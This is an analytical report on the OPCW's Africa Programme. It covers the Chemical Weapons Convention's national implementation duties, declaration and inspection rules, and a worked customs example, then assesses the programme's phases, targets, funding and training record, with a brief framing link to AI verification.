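# The OPCW Programme for Africa: its record in building capacity under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and what it suggests for AI verification

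## What the Chemical Weapons Convention requires of a state

The OPCW Programme for Africa helps African governments carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an intergovernmental body in The Hague, set up the programme in 2007 and has run it in three-year phases. Its formal title is the Programme to Strengthen Cooperation with Africa on the Chemical Weapons Convention, or the Africa Programme for short. It trains officials, customs officers, emergency responders and laboratory chemists, and helps governments write the laws the treaty requires. Its record is relevant to artificial intelligence because states with few specialists may also have to help check a global agreement on that technology.

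The Convention dates from January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. The 193 states that have joined, called States Parties, each promise never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they have. According to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, States Parties declared stocks of 72,304 tons, all now destroyed. The United States was the last to finish destroying its stocks, in July 2023.

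The remaining work has no obvious end date, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses and factories and traders handle them every day. The Convention requires each government to track these chemicals within its own country. The Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff, then checks what governments report.

### Four articles

A state's domestic obligations start with Article VII, on national implementation. Each State Party must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state itself to do, and back the ban with criminal penalties that also apply to its citizens abroad. It must also name a National Authority to deal with the OPCW and other members, and inform the OPCW of the laws and administrative measures it has adopted.

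Article VI gives members the right to make, trade and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. In exchange, a state must make sure that nobody on its territory uses them for anything else. It must send the OPCW reports, called declarations, on its relevant chemicals, plants and trade within 30 days of joining and every year after that, and it must let inspectors into the plants.

Article X covers protection against chemical weapons. A member that suffers or is threatened with a chemical attack can ask for help through the OPCW, whose Director-General must then open an investigation within 24 hours. Every member must contribute money to an assistance fund, agree to supply help on demand, or state what help it could offer.

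Under Article XI, which covers economic and technological development, members undertake to help one another obtain chemicals, equipment and scientific information for peaceful purposes. They may not use the Convention to justify trade restrictions that it does not provide for.

African governments value some of these articles more than others. In *Enhancing the Role of the OPCW in Building Africa's Capacity*, a brief for the Institute for Security Studies, Broodryk and Stotti (2011) judged that technical assistance and technology transfer were probably the most relevant part of the treaty for a continent struggling with poverty and unemployment. The OPCW's Deputy Director-General described African priorities as "more focussed on development and security" (OPCW, 2019). A government that sends chemists to a laboratory course can therefore see it as development under Article XI, while the government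 funding the course can see it as support for checks under Article VI.

### The National Authority and the initial measures

The treaty lets a state "designate or establish" a National Authority, so a desk in an existing ministry is enough. When Mauritania activated its own in May 2011, Broodryk and Stotti described its tasks as dealing with the OPCW and other members, submitting the mandatory declarations and accompanying OPCW officials on inspections of industrial sites. In practice, a National Authority also gets the implementing law drafted, consults the ministries and pushes for a place on the legislative agenda. Of the 193 States Parties, only Somalia had not named a National Authority by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), the organisation's annual review of national laws.

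The same document sets out what the OPCW looks for in those laws. In 2013 the members agreed on a list of "initial measures", the minimum for a state that has no chemical weapons and no plant to declare. There are seven:

- definitions of the Convention's terms, so that "chemical weapon" or "precursor" (an ingredient from which a toxic chemical is made) means the same in a national court as in the treaty;
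- a control regime for toxic and listed chemicals, including reports on imports and exports;
- a list of prohibited acts;
- penalties for committing them;
- extraterritorial reach, meaning that the criminal law applies to citizens abroad;
- a legal basis for regulations, so that a ministry can issue detailed rules without going back to parliament;
- a National Authority.

States with declarable plants also need what the OPCW calls additional measures. These include duties on companies to report production, licences for any plant that makes the most dangerous chemicals, protection for confidential business data, and a guarantee that inspectors can enter and that plant staff will help them. A state can therefore meet all seven initial measures without a law that requires factories to admit inspectors. This is reasonable for a country with no declarable plants, but it leaves a gap if one is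 built.

### Schedules, declarations and inspections

The Convention lists the chemicals that need monitoring, called "scheduled chemicals", in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers those with little or no peaceful use, such as mustard gas and the nerve agents sarin and VX. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that have some legitimate uses but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and triethanolamine.

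The Convention requires two kinds of declaration about Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. One covers individual plants above a threshold. The other covers national totals for how much of each chemical the country produced, imported and exported in the past year (and, for Schedule 2, processed and consumed), with imports and exports broken down by partner country. The difference matters for Africa because a country with no chemical plants can still have to report its trade to the OPCW.

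The thresholds and inspection rules for plants stand in an annex to the treaty, in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*:

| Activity at the plant site | The state declares it above | The OPCW can inspect it above | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing, processing or consuming a Schedule 2 precursor | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Producing a Schedule 3 chemical | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
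| Synthesising organic chemicals outside the schedules | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| The same, where the chemical contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

(For the three toxic chemicals in Schedule 2, as opposed to the precursors, the thresholds are far lower: declaration starts at 100 kilograms, and for one of them at a single kilogram. Both sides can agree to extend a visit. Schedule 1 chemicals have a stricter regime of their own, with systematic inspection of the few facilities that may make them.)

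An inspection team compares the plant with its declaration and looks for any sign of a Schedule 1 chemical. For Schedule 2 plants it also checks that nobody has diverted the declared chemical. No site receives more than two of these routine visits a year. For the plants in the last three rows of the table, a state's yearly total cannot exceed three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, or 20 if that is lower. A state would need 340 sites to reach 20 visits. A state with one or two declared plants would host a few inspectors for a day, and perhaps not every year.

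### One shipment, from the port to The Hague

Suppose an ink maker in a coastal African country orders two tonnes of thiodiglycol from a supplier in Europe. Thiodiglycol is a solvent used in inks and dyes, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas, which is why the Convention lists it in Schedule 2.

The Convention binds states, so a company has no obligations under it until a national law creates them. Such a law requires an ink maker importing a Schedule 2 chemical, for example, to report what it is buying, how much and from where, and penalises it for failing to do so. Without the law, the National Authority can request these figures but cannot compel the company to provide them, and customs has no ground under the Convention to hold the shipment. The law must also restrict where the chemical comes from, because member states may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with states outside the Convention.

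When the drums reach the port, a customs officer has the invoice and perhaps a few minutes to check them. The seller may have used a trade name, so the reliable identifier is the registry number that chemists assign to each substance (111-48-8 for thiodiglycol). An officer trained to look for this number will match it to the schedules and notify the National Authority. An officer without that training sees an industrial solvent, collects the duty and lets it through. Even if the law is perfect and the importer honest, the country then has no record at the border that a scheduled chemical came in.

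A laboratory matters in a rarer case, where the paperwork is false. If the officer suspects that a drum does not hold what its label claims, somebody has to analyse a sample. A country with no capable laboratory must send the sample abroad, hold the goods on suspicion or let them go, and a prosecutor who wants to use the penalties in the new law has little to put before a judge. (The laboratories that analyse samples for the OPCW itself are a separate and much smaller group, which has to pass the organisation's own proficiency tests.)

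The National Authority now has to turn the customs note and the importer's report into a declaration. It adds the two tonnes to the national import total, listed under the supplier's country, and that total is due in The Hague within 90 days of the end of the year. The state must also declare the ink maker's factory as a plant site, because the factory will use more than one tonne of a Schedule 2 precursor, even though it makes no scheduled chemical itself. If the previous year's declaration did not anticipate the purchase, the state must declare the planned use at least five days before it begins. A National Authority that learns of the shipment from the annual customs statistics has already missed that deadline. At two tonnes, the factory is below the ten-tonne threshold for inspection.

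Many national systems have gaps even when the law exists. In an overview, the OPCW reports that some National Authorities do not hear from other ministries about relevant changes in the law, and that staff turnover and poor record-keeping make reporting harder. According to the OPCW's *National Implementation Framework*, enforcing the rules on transfers takes effective cooperation between agencies as well as trade law.

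In the last step, the Secretariat receives the figures. The supplier's government must also declare the sale, so the two reports should agree. If the exporting state declares two tonnes and the importing state declares nothing, the Secretariat can see the discrepancy, which may be the only evidence that an officer waved the drums through. That evidence can take more than a year to arrive, because a shipment that lands in January need not appear in any annual total until late March of the following year. The declarations therefore record trade after the fact, and stopping a bad shipment depends almost wholly on the people at the port.

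Some of these failures are easier to find than others. An outsider can find a missing law by reading the statute book. A lack of skills among border officials may show up only as a mismatch between two sets of records, and the lack of a laboratory may go unnoticed until the country needs one.

### Which African states belong, and how much industry they have

Africa has 52 States Parties, every African member of the United Nations except Egypt and South Sudan. The only other states outside the treaty are Israel, which has signed but not ratified it, and North Korea. When Broodryk and Stotti published their brief in 2011, there were 50 African States Parties, and Angola, Egypt and Somalia were outside. Angola and Somalia have since joined, and South Sudan became independent a few weeks after the brief came out. Egypt has long refused to join until Israel gives up its nuclear ambiguity and enters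 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons.

Gaps in membership affect neighbouring states. Six African members border South Sudan, and their traders may not send Schedule 2 chemicals there. For a Schedule 3 chemical, the exporting state must obtain a certificate from the recipient state that names the end user and promises that nobody will pass the goods on. The OPCW can vouch only for its members, which do not include Egypt, and Broodryk and Stotti reported a wide belief that Egypt held a stockpile or could quickly produce one. This makes the common description of Africa as "a continent free of chemical weapons", which the OPCW's Deputy Director-General used in the OPCW remarks of 2019, hard to take literally.

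Probably only a minority of the 52 African members, perhaps a small one, have a plant big enough to inspect. This is a rough estimate, because the OPCW's yearly overview breaks down national laws by region but not plants, and the available descriptions are loose: a "developing chemical industry" in the 2019 remarks, and a "relatively small" one in Angola in the 2011 brief. According to its OPCW conference paper, the Secretariat had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in "more than 80" States Parties by August 2025. If those include most of the 52 members in Eastern Europe and the Western group, only thirty or forty are left among the 141 members in Asia, Latin America and Africa, and Asia has several large chemical producers. The estimate is less useful for plants that are large enough to declare but too small to inspect, like the ink maker's, and a state that does not know its own industry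 will not have declared those either.

The Convention places the same basic duties on countries with no chemical plants mainly because the initial measures concern people and goods more than factories. If the ban applied only where there was industry, someone could buy, store or broker a weapon's ingredients elsewhere without committing a crime. Scheduled chemicals also pass through ports in countries that make none of them. The OPCW's Executive Council, its governing board of 41 states, has become more concerned with armed groups than the treaty's drafters were, and declared in 2017 that chemical weapons in the hands of non-state actors threaten the Convention's whole purpose. Such groups can obtain chemicals from a supplier across a poorly controlled border without having a chemical industry of their own.

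The burden of legislating is a serious argument against it. A ministry with a handful of lawyers has to draft, consult on and pass a technical statute against a danger its public has never experienced, while the treaty's benefits under Article XI do not obviously depend on that statute. The OPCW overview lists "lower priority in view of other pressing issues" among the reasons why governments have not legislated. To reduce this work, Broodryk and Stotti proposed one law and one control body for nuclear, biological and chemical goods together, on the model of South Africa's non-proliferation act and the council that administers it. A small state would then avoid drafting three laws and three sets of customs rules, though its port officers would still have to learn three lists.

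## The programme's phases and targets since 2007

The Director-General sends the Executive Council a plan for each three-year phase of the Africa Programme. These plans are good evidence of what the OPCW meant to change, and outsiders can judge it against them. If the Secretariat wrote in 2023 that 28 African states would have all the initial measures in law by the end of 2025, anyone can check how many did. But the plans are not evidence that a course took place, or that the customs officers who attended it changed how they worked.

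### A programme instead of an office

In early 2007 the States Parties had still not decided whether the OPCW should open an office in Africa. That March the Director-General told the Executive Council that the Secretariat could develop a programme for Africa in the meantime, according to the OPCW's *The Programme to Strengthen Cooperation with Africa on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), one of his office's yearly reports. He wanted the remaining African states to join the Convention and those that had joined to implement it fully. The job went to the International Cooperation and Assistance Division, the part of the Secretariat that runs training. The founding note followed on 26 September 2007.

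American diplomats described the proposal differently in a leaked cable of October 2007, which appears in the *Cablegate* collection on Scoop, a New Zealand news site. They wrote that the Director-General had offered the programme "in lieu of" an office, and that the African group gave it fairly wide support. This is one delegation's account. If the wording is accurate, the programme settled the question of an office rather than filling the time before a decision. An office would have put permanent staff on the continent, whereas the Secretariat has generally run the programme with its existing staff.

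According to the same cable, Iran and South Africa had pressed for the OPCW's budget to shift towards cooperation and assistance, but settled for compromise language about finding additional voluntary funding. The programme has followed roughly that pattern since, with the regular budget funding its core and donors paying for extras.

Under the founding note, the programme was to run for three years, and the Secretariat had to develop a way to assess the results at the end. A conference of all members called on the Secretariat in 2013 to continue the programme, but in 2014 it was still promising to consider, when the current phase ended, whether the programme was necessary.

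### Seven phases

By 2025 the Director-General had extended the programme five times, according to the OPCW's 2025 report of the same title, and a seventh phase was in preparation.

| Phase | Objectives | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2008–2010 | Founding aims: bring the remaining African states into the Convention and help members carry it out in full | The programme begins, with an assessment due after three years |
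| Second, 2011–2013 | Three: full implementation; more African participation in chemistry and protection activities; universal membership | Mentoring between National Authorities; short internships for people who draft laws |
| Third, 2014–2016 | Four: the same three, plus regional and subregional cooperation | A list of obstacles; activities set out year by year |
| Fourth, 2017–2019 | Seven | The Secretariat announces a results-based plan, with baselines and targets |
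| Fifth, 2020–2022 | Eight: laws; National Authorities; border controls; emergency response; chemical safety and security; laboratories; peaceful chemistry; visibility and partnerships | Follow-up plans for every trainee; a Steering Committee; special projects for donors |
| Sixth, 2023–2025 | Seven: the same, with National Authorities folded into the objective on laws | Numerical targets for outcomes as well as activities |
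| Seventh, 2026–2028 | Drawn up in consultation with African members during 2025 | First regional discussion of progress, scheduled for June 2026 |

Universal membership of the Convention was half of the programme's original purpose, but it received less emphasis as states joined. It was one of four objectives in 2014, the last item in a list of outreach ideas by 2020, and not among the objectives in 2023. That seems reasonable, since only Egypt and South Sudan are still outside the Convention, and Egypt's reasons have little to do with training.

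The second and third phases' objective of more participation is odder, because the Secretariat can achieve it by running more courses and filling more seats, and a country can send people to all of them without a bill reaching its parliament. The Secretariat's reasons for changing the objectives were not very informative. According to the OPCW's 2012 report on the programme, the Secretariat had realigned them for the second phase to give it "more relevance, focus, and scope". The Secretariat used the same phrase for the third phase.

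The Director-General's plans for the second to sixth phases are all dated between February and April of their first years, so each of these phases had begun before the Council saw its plan.

### From lists of activities to outcomes

The plan for 2014–2016, the OPCW's *The Third Phase of the Programme to Strengthen Cooperation with Africa* (2014), opens with an account of what was going wrong. National Authorities had too little money and too few staff. Ministers and members of parliament did not know the Convention, and many National Authorities did not know what help the OPCW could give them. Delays in passing laws left National Authorities without a legal basis for enforcing the Convention or even for collecting the information they had to send to the OPCW.

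An annex then lists the Secretariat's planned activities for each year. The 2014 list includes customs courses, help for at least two laboratories, two mentorships between National Authorities and the promotion of online learning. "Increased participation in assistance-and-protection courses" appears under all three years. The annex does not link these activities to the obstacles. The Secretariat could fulfil the mentorship item by arranging two mentorships, whether or not the mentored offices worked any better afterwards. The item closest to a result, listed for 2016, committed the Secretariat to helping two laboratories work towards accreditation (a formal recognition of competence), but did not require that they obtain it.

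In September 2016 the OPCW announced that the fourth phase would switch to results-based management, which means deciding first what should change and then choosing activities that might bring the change about. It promised baselines, targets, indicators, timelines and a statement of the resources required. The fourth phase had seven objectives (OPCW, 2018), and by the fifth phase the method followed a standard layout.

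The OPCW's *The Fifth Phase of the Programme to Strengthen Cooperation with Africa* (2020) has a table for each objective, with columns for activities, short-term results (outputs) and long-term results (outcomes). For instance, the Secretariat planned to train teachers from customs training institutions in nine countries that had not taken part before. The intended output was an institution with an action plan for adding the Convention's trade rules to its curriculum, and the intended outcome was a state that trains its own customs officers in those rules. This is an improvement on a list of activities because a reader can see where the plan might fail. For example, an institution may not change its curriculum after its teachers have been trained.

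Nearly all the numerical targets were for activities such as training. The Secretariat planned for 480 participants in emergency-response training and 150 chemists in laboratory courses, but for legislation it promised only that "a greater number" of states would have laws covering all the initial measures. At the time, 25 of the 52 African members had such laws, 10 had laws covering some of the measures and 17 had no legislation, so one more state would have met the target.

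### The sixth phase's targets

The Secretariat put numbers on the outcomes in the OPCW's *The Sixth Phase of the Programme to Strengthen Cooperation with Africa* (2023). Its main commitments, each for the end of 2025, were these:

| Objective | What the Secretariat would deliver | Outcome it expected |
|---|---|---|
| National laws | Legislative review forums for 6 states; general training on the Convention for 30 | 28 states with all initial measures in law; 15 states supporting one another |
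| Border controls | Courses for customs officials from 15 states, customs training institutions in 8 and customs laboratories in 15 | 15 states with "robust capacities" to enforce the trade rules; 8 training their own officers; 15 with laboratories that support customs |
| Emergency response | Training for 300 responders from 35 states; planning help for 15; hospital training for 10; investigation training for 10 | 35 states better prepared; 15 with national protection programmes; 10 with hospitals ready for chemical casualties; 10 able to investigate an attack |
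| Chemical safety and security | Training and awareness for 30 states; a workshop on laws for 15 | 15 states with better management of chemicals |
| Laboratories | Courses for 90 chemists from 20 states; proficiency-test support for 3 laboratories; maintenance training for 10 | 20 states with reliable laboratories; 3 laboratories doing better in the tests, one of them designated; 10 states with better equipment |
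| Peaceful chemistry | Sponsorship for 300 scientists to attend conferences; 12 fellowships; 15 research projects; courses | 500 scientists using or passing on what they learned |
| Visibility and partnerships | 300 more members for an online network; 3 bulletins; 6 Steering Committee meetings | No number; among other things, a "fair share" of OPCW support for Africa |

Apart from the target of 28 states for laws, nearly every number in the outcome column matches the number for an activity or its output. Officials from fifteen states are to take a customs course, and fifteen states are then expected to have robust capacities at the border. Ten hospitals are to take part in training, and ten states are expected to have hospitals ready to receive casualties. The plan therefore assumes that every state that sends people to a course will benefit from it. It also has no test for "robust" or "better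 prepared". If the Secretariat later reported that fifteen states had robust capacities, an outsider could not tell whether it had checked the borders or only counted the states that attended the course.

Two of the targets are much better because the OPCW has its own test for each. A law must cover the seven initial measures, and a laboratory must pass proficiency tests to be designated. An Algerian laboratory met the second target in April 2024. The count for the legislation target was 25 in April 2025, with eight months of the phase left.

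The target for laws was also ambitious. The Secretariat counted 23 African states with all the initial measures in August 2016 and again in January 2023, when 10 more had some and 19 had reported none. It wanted five more states with all the measures in three years, after no net gain in more than six. The fifth-phase plan, which came between the two counts, gave a figure of 25. Governments seldom repeal such laws, so the fall from 25 to 23 probably came from a change in how the Secretariat counted or judged them. The target of 28 is therefore an increase of three or five, depending on the baseline.

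### What trainees and National Authorities had to do

The Secretariat can run courses but cannot change a country's customs manual, so from the fifth phase on the plans describe the programme as a joint venture and give the African side its own duties.

The main instrument is a follow-up plan that each trainee takes home. In 2020 the OPCW called it a post-participation plan and described the system as mandatory. The Secretariat was to write a plan for each activity, listing actions it could reasonably expect of participants, and send copies to the National Authority and the country's diplomatic mission in The Hague. Participants would report their progress through surveys. Their employers would give them permission to carry out the plan and, where possible, a room or equipment. A plan might ask a customs officer to brief the National Authority, teach her colleagues to look for the registry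 number on an invoice, and ask the training school to add this check to its course.

In the 2023 version, trainees receive a "basic" post-training plan meant for "guiding and encouraging". They should still report to their National Authority, pass on what they learned and take part in a later assessment of the programme's impact. Employers no longer have a listed role, though the OPCW still names their cooperation among the assumptions that success depends on. The change of tone may simply be realistic, since the Secretariat cannot penalise another government's officer for doing nothing.

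The National Authority has more to do. It should:

- nominate the people best placed to use the training;
- keep a database of the individuals and institutions that the OPCW has trained;
- support and coordinate their work afterwards;
- report to the Secretariat on what came of it.

This arrangement is weak because it relies on the office that the programme is trying to strengthen. The fifth-phase plan describes National Authorities with limited money and staff, whose personnel change often enough to need repeated training. A National Authority that consists of one official with other duties is unlikely to track thirty former trainees. The Secretariat could do it from The Hague instead, but with some 850 African participants in the year to May 2025, that is hardly more practical. The database at least costs little, and a government that keeps one knows whom to call when a drum at the port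 does not match its label.

### Who pays and who advises

The OPCW funds the programme mainly from its regular budget, to which all members contribute. Published amounts cover only part of the programme's life. According to the OPCW's 2013 report on the programme, voluntary contributions to the second phase came to €1,165,140. For the third phase, the OPCW reported €992,000 from the regular budget and €586,000 in voluntary contributions. The third-phase total works out to about €526,000 a year, or roughly €10,000 a year for each African member. This money was for activities, so the total probably excludes the salaries of Secretariat staff.

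Voluntary funding fell by about half between the two phases. The end of a three-year Norwegian grant in 2013 may account for some of the drop, although Norway remained a donor. Despite the promise in 2016 to state the resources required, neither the fifth nor the sixth plan includes a budget, so readers cannot work out from them the planned cost of a new law or of training a responder.

Donors usually fund specific activities. Norway's grant covered laboratory managers, customs officials, emergency responders and a course on the chemistry of natural products. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2015/259* (2015) made the Africa Programme a separate project, whose activities included a forum for National Authorities and a regional customs course. Since 2020 the Secretariat has also offered donors ready-made special projects outside the regular budget. It called the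 fifth phase "scalable" because the amount of work would depend on how many of these projects were sponsored. One of the first seven, on chemical incidents and armed groups in French-speaking West Africa, was still under way in 2025. The OPCW announced ten new proposals in mid-2024. The recent donors are Canada, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. African governments contribute in kind, mostly by hosting events.

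Donors' interests therefore shape the voluntary part of the programme alongside African priorities. The Steering Committee is the only standing body where donors and African states meet to discuss the programme. Its members are two National Authorities from each African subregion, which the African group chooses and which rotate every year. Donors, the African Union and regional economic communities attend as observers, and the programme's coordinator at the Secretariat acts as secretary. The committee meets twice a year, usually in June and November. Fernando Arias, the Director-General, addressed its second meeting in November 2020 and its third in June 2021. The pandemic had begun within weeks of the fifth-phase plan, and at the third meeting he said the Secretariat had "intensified the delivery of online training activities" (Arias, 2021, *Introductory Remarks by the Director-General,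 Fernando Arias, at the Third Meeting*).

The committee's role is to support, advise and guide. The plans give it no power to approve spending or reject a target. Its members change every year and a phase lasts three years, so few of them can follow a target from adoption to deadline.

### The seventh phase

Preparation for the 2026–2028 phase followed the same routine as for the previous two phases. In March 2025 the Secretariat sent African members a survey of their needs. It planned to discuss the answers with National Authorities in Tunis in June and to settle the concept with them in November. The Director-General was then to submit the concept to the Executive Council in March 2026.

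The programme still uses the terms "outputs" and "outcomes". The OPCW's *Call for Nominations for the Twenty-Fourth Regional Meeting of National Authorities* (2026) lists a session on the new phase's "priorities, outcomes, outputs, and progress" in Monrovia, Liberia, in June 2026. Another session covered whether customs officers had carried out their post-training plans, with presentations by the Secretariat and two states. National Authorities that wanted to speak had to say what their governments had done as a result of OPCW training. These are the right things to ask about, but a seven-minute presentation by the office responsible is a weak check.

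The timing of the larger assessment is a bigger problem. Under the sixth-phase plan, the Secretariat and the National Authorities are to assess the programme's impact one year after that phase ends, around the end of 2026. The seventh phase will be a year old by then. Its designers knew what African governments were asking for, but they did not have the assessment's results, which should show what the previous three years of training achieved. The first plan that could use those results from the start would be one for 2029.

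## Training for officials, customs officers and emergency responders

Training takes up most of the Africa Programme's working year. Each year the Director-General reports to the Executive Council on the programme's courses and meetings, usually giving the dates, place, attendance and participants' countries. These reports are good evidence that the events took place and that people came, but they contain much less about what participants did after they went home.

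### How many people the programme reaches

In its 2025 report on the programme, the OPCW counted 58 activities between June 2024 and May 2025, with some 850 African participants from 46 states. The Secretariat organised 26 of these activities specifically for Africa. Most of the others were worldwide courses that some Africans attended. Earlier reports allow a longer series:

| Period | Activities | African participants | African states taking part |
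|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | 391 or 392 | – |
| 2020 | about 44 | 399 | – |
| 2021 | 52 planned | 1,016 | 33 by the end of August |
| 2022 | 58 | about 1,100 | 42 by the end of August |
| 2020–2022 together | 154 | some 2,500 | 47 |
| 2023 | 54 planned | – | – |
| June 2024 to May 2025 | 58 | some 850 | 46 |

(The activities for 2020 and the participants for 2022 are estimates, from subtracting the other two years from the three-year total.)

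African attendance in 2021 was more than two and a half times that of 2019, mainly because the pandemic had moved the courses online, where one course could take more people than most training grounds. In March 2021, for example, 182 emergency responders, 47 of them African, from 41 countries took an online course on sampling in contaminated places, according to the OPCW's report for that year.

The OPCW reported in 2022 that Africa's share of attendance at its training worldwide had risen from 15.8 per cent in 2019 to around 25 per cent in 2020 and 2021, and attributed the rise partly to its efforts to publicise the programme. The 2020 increase is misleading, because worldwide attendance fell from 2,476 to 1,550 while African attendance rose only from 392 to 399. The growth in African attendance in 2021 is more convincing, since Africa kept its share while attendance from other regions also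 rose steeply. Over the whole fifth phase, Africa's share was nearly 27 per cent, which is also its share of the OPCW's membership.

The rows of the table are hard to compare. Until 2023 the Director-General reported up to 31 August, listed the autumn's events as plans and gave the details a year later. By 2025 the reporting year ran from June to May, so the last row covers parts of two calendar years. The plans were also more accurate for the number of events than for attendance. In September 2022 the Secretariat expected the fifth phase to reach some 2,750 people, of whom about 2,040 had already taken part. The OPCW's 2023 report gave a final total of some 2,500. The Secretariat had held 23 of the 24 events it planned for that autumn, but about 460 Africans attended instead of the expected 700.

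The totals probably count attendances rather than people. Between October 2024 and April 2025 the Secretariat ran a four-part course for police from French-speaking Africa on investigating chemical incidents. Eighteen officers took each of the first two parts and 14 took each of the last two, which makes 64 attendances by perhaps 18 people. The published attendance figures for about 45 of that year's 58 activities add up to some 760, counting every appearance. The OPCW's total was 850, so it probably removed few repeats.

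The number of states taking part is the most impressive figure, but a state counts if it sends just one delegate. Every African member except Comoros sent somebody during the fifth phase or in the year to May 2025. Chad, Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea and Eswatini are on the 2025 list because their officials attended a two-day conference on legislation in Namibia, and they sent nobody to that year's customs or emergency courses. Uganda sent people to nearly all of those courses that were open to it.

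### Courses and mentors for National Authorities

New officials at a National Authority can begin with a general course on the Convention. One such course, held over three days in Lomé, Togo, in August 2022, taught 35 people from 20 African states about the treaty's obligations and included practical exercises. It also taught them to design their own training courses, since a National Authority has to explain the rules to ministries and companies unfamiliar with them.

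A separate course covers declarations and inspections. At the 2019 course in The Hague, participants did role-play exercises with the OPCW's electronic declaration software, and the Dutch government provided a chemical plant for a mock inspection (OPCW, 2020). An official who has filled in a practice declaration for something like the ink maker's thiodiglycol is more likely to know that a planned purchase must be declared in advance. During the pandemic the Secretariat turned the course into several weeks of self-study with live sessions, and it has kept the course online since.

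African attendance has varied widely. Eight African states sent people in 2019 and two in spring 2021. Twenty-two Africans came in February 2022 and 24 in spring 2023, but only four in April 2025, from Burundi, the Gambia, Kenya and Morocco. The low 2025 figure may reflect a lack of nominations, or some governments may believe that a country without declarable plants has nothing to learn. But any country that imports scheduled chemicals must declare its national trade totals every year. National Authorities also lose staff often, so four trainees a year are too few to keep 52 offices supplied with people who know how to file a declaration.

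The regional meeting of National Authorities is much better attended. Officials meet for three days each year to compare experience, hear from the Secretariat and agree on the programme's next objectives. At the June 2024 meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, they also discussed the needs of states in conflict. The meeting drew 21 African states online in 2021 and 16 in 2022, then 40 in person in Harare in 2023 and 39 in Yaoundé. Online delivery raised attendance at technical courses but lowered it at these meetings, perhaps because officials value the informal conversations or the travel.

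Most governments send one person, as 36 African states did to the worldwide meeting in The Hague in November 2024. The agenda included mismatches between the import and export figures that states declare. This information is useful to a National Authority only if its delegate passes it on to customs. Only eight Africans, from Algeria, Angola, Mauritius and South Africa, attended a meeting with the chemical industry in Doha in October 2024.

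In 2022 the Secretariat also listed among the main lessons of the fifth phase that training an institution works better than training scattered individuals, citing its work with single laboratories on a fixed plan. The National Implementation Framework applies a similar idea to governments. It is a step-by-step guide to carrying out the Convention, and the Secretariat helps each government develop its own version. In the year to May 2025 it was helping Kenya, Mauritania, Togo, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The 2025 report lists no completed framework, so it is too early to judge whether the method works, but a framework at least gives the government a plan it can still use after the person who wrote it leaves.

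Mentorship pairs two National Authorities, which normally visit each other for a few days. Officials from India's National Authority went to Kenya from 3 to 7 June 2024, and Kenyan officials went to India from 23 to 27 September. India has a large chemical industry, so its officials probably deal every month with declarations and inspections that their Kenyan colleagues seldom see. Working through a real file with someone who does the same job is different from hearing a lecture, and ten days of visits cost little. The OPCW said the exchange was "successfully conducted", but it published only the dates and did not report any new procedure, form or decision in Nairobi that resulted from the visits.

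Other pairs include Morocco and Mauritania, France and Côte d'Ivoire, Brazil and Mozambique, and the United Kingdom and Zambia. The Secretariat believes these pairings work well partly because the two sides often share a language or a way of working. They can also be slow. Officials from Côte d'Ivoire visited France's National Authority in December 2019, and the pandemic delayed the French return visit until March 2022. By then some of the people who had met in 2019 may have changed jobs.

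### Customs officers

Customs training is the part of the programme where a failure would matter most. An officer first has to find the chemical's registry number on the invoice, because a single customs tariff code can cover a whole family of chemicals. She then needs to know whether national law requires a licence and which of the Convention's transfer rules applies. For example, an end-user certificate is necessary only when a Schedule 3 chemical is being exported to a country outside the Convention. If something looks wrong, she has to decide whether it justifies opening the container, which takes time and may be dangerous. Finally, she has to tell the National Authority.

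The Secretariat covered most of these steps in a three-day online course in May 2021, run with the World Customs Organization, the intergovernmental body that sets common standards for customs services. Participants studied the Convention's transfer rules, licensing, the selection of risky cargo and the physical inspection of chemicals. They worked through imaginary shipments with experts from both organisations and discussed why two countries report different figures for the same trade. Seventeen Africans from ten states took part. The OPCW's summaries of its customs courses in 2021, 2023 and 2025 mention no drill in finding a listed chemical on an invoice, so it is unclear how much officers practise this step, on which all the others depend.

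A more recent workshop, in May 2025, took place at the OPCW's Centre for Chemistry and Technology in the Netherlands. The 28 participants from ten African states were customs and police officers, and staff who handle customs matters at National Authorities. They did tabletop exercises, in which a group talks through a scenario and decides what to do, and watched demonstrations of laboratory work and equipment. (Chemists from customs laboratories have courses of their own.)

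The Secretariat cannot train every customs officer in Africa in person, so it concentrates on instructors from customs academies, who can then teach each new intake without further help. A three-day workshop in Luanda, Angola, in December 2024 followed this model for Portuguese-speaking countries. The Secretariat organised it with the World Customs Organization and Angola's National Authority, and Brazil, Portugal and Zimbabwe contributed experts. The 39 participants, 21 of them from six African states, discussed how to include the Convention in national curricula and how to repeat the training at home.

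Training instructors is a sensible way to spend a small budget, since one good instructor may reach hundreds of officers. But it can fail at more points than a direct course. The academy has to change its syllabus, keep the instructor and update the material when the Convention's schedules change. The yearly reports do not include the number of academies that now teach the subject or of officers who have learned it there.

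Customs work is a small part of the programme. Of the 155 activities in the provisional list for the fifth phase, seven concerned border controls, including those for customs laboratories, compared with 48 on emergency response and about 40 on national implementation. In the year to May 2025, the customs workshops in Luanda and the Netherlands together had 49 African participants, who came from 15 states and made up less than 6 per cent of the year's attendance. The sixth phase's target for customs courses was also 15 states, which shows how little training it required.

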